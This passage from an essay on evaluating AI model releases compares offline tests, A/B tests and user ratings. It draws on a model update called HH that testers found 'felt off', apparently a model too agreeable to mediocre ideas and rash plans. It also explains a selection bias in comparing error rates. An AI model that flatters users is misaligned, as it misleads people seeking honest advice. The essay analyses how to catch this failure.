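5. Use the A/B test to choose among the versions that are left.

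The fourth step is the hardest to get right. OpenAI now says it will block launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics are good, which would have stopped HH. But letting a few testers veto a launch would give their taste a lot of power, and they might reject a friendlier model that does no harm. Turning their objection into a test avoids both problems. When testers said HH "felt off", the team could have written a few hundred prompts with mediocre ideas, angry messages and rash plans, and run them on HH and an earlier version. This would have delayed the update by days, and nobody urgently needed the update.

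### What users notice and tests miss

There is a good case for giving users more influence than this order gives them. Offline tests cover only what their designers thought of, and OpenAI's missed a fault that users were complaining about within two days. OpenAI argues that real use helps it spot subtle changes in tone and style and learn what matters most to people. Use also changes over time. OpenAI says people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and a fixed set of prompts would not have reflected that change.

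This supports listening to users more strongly than it supports averaging their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The users in the A/B test had tried the same model, and their ratings and return visits favoured it. The problem was exposed by people describing it in words and posting examples, which a thumbs-up rate can't provide. If a team runs an A/B test, someone should read a sample of the conversations before the release decision, including some that users rated highly.

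Teams can also make offline tests more like real use. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI uses prompts resembling live traffic to estimate how often a model will break OpenAI's content rules after release. OpenAI says earlier estimates of this kind could predict whether a new model would cause a very large increase in violations. That is useful for catching another HH, but the method was designed for prohibited content and may miss smaller changes.

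### Decisions that user signals suit

User signals are very good for finding failures. OpenAI notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, so a reviewer who reads a hundred disliked answers will probably find more problems than one who reads a hundred random ones. To test factual accuracy, OpenAI similarly takes conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error and checks whether GPT-6 Astra makes any error or repeats the reported one. It warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use.

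Such a set is less suitable for comparing an old model with a new one. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of questions wrong and their errors are unrelated. If a team collects questions that the old model got wrong, the new model will fail only 10 percent of them and appear to make a tenth as many errors, although the two are equally accurate. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on its set, and this effect could explain some of the gap if the set includes Sol's mistakes. Testing both models on random questions with known answers avoids the problem.

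The team can also use user signals to compare how easy versions are to use, once it knows that they are equally accurate. If two layouts present the same correct calculation, users are the best judges of which one is easier to follow. They are also the best judges of an answer's speed, how much jargon it should use, and whether the conclusion should come first. The number of people who ask what an answer meant is a more specific measure than a thumbs up.

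For entertainment products, enjoyment is the goal, so likes and return visits measure something the team wants to know. Meta had good reason to judge its AI characters by engagement, even though it gave predicted likes only a minor role in training. But more use isn't always better for the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. Still, the finding is reason enough for a company that makes AI companions to ask its heaviest users how they are doing before it counts their hours as a success.
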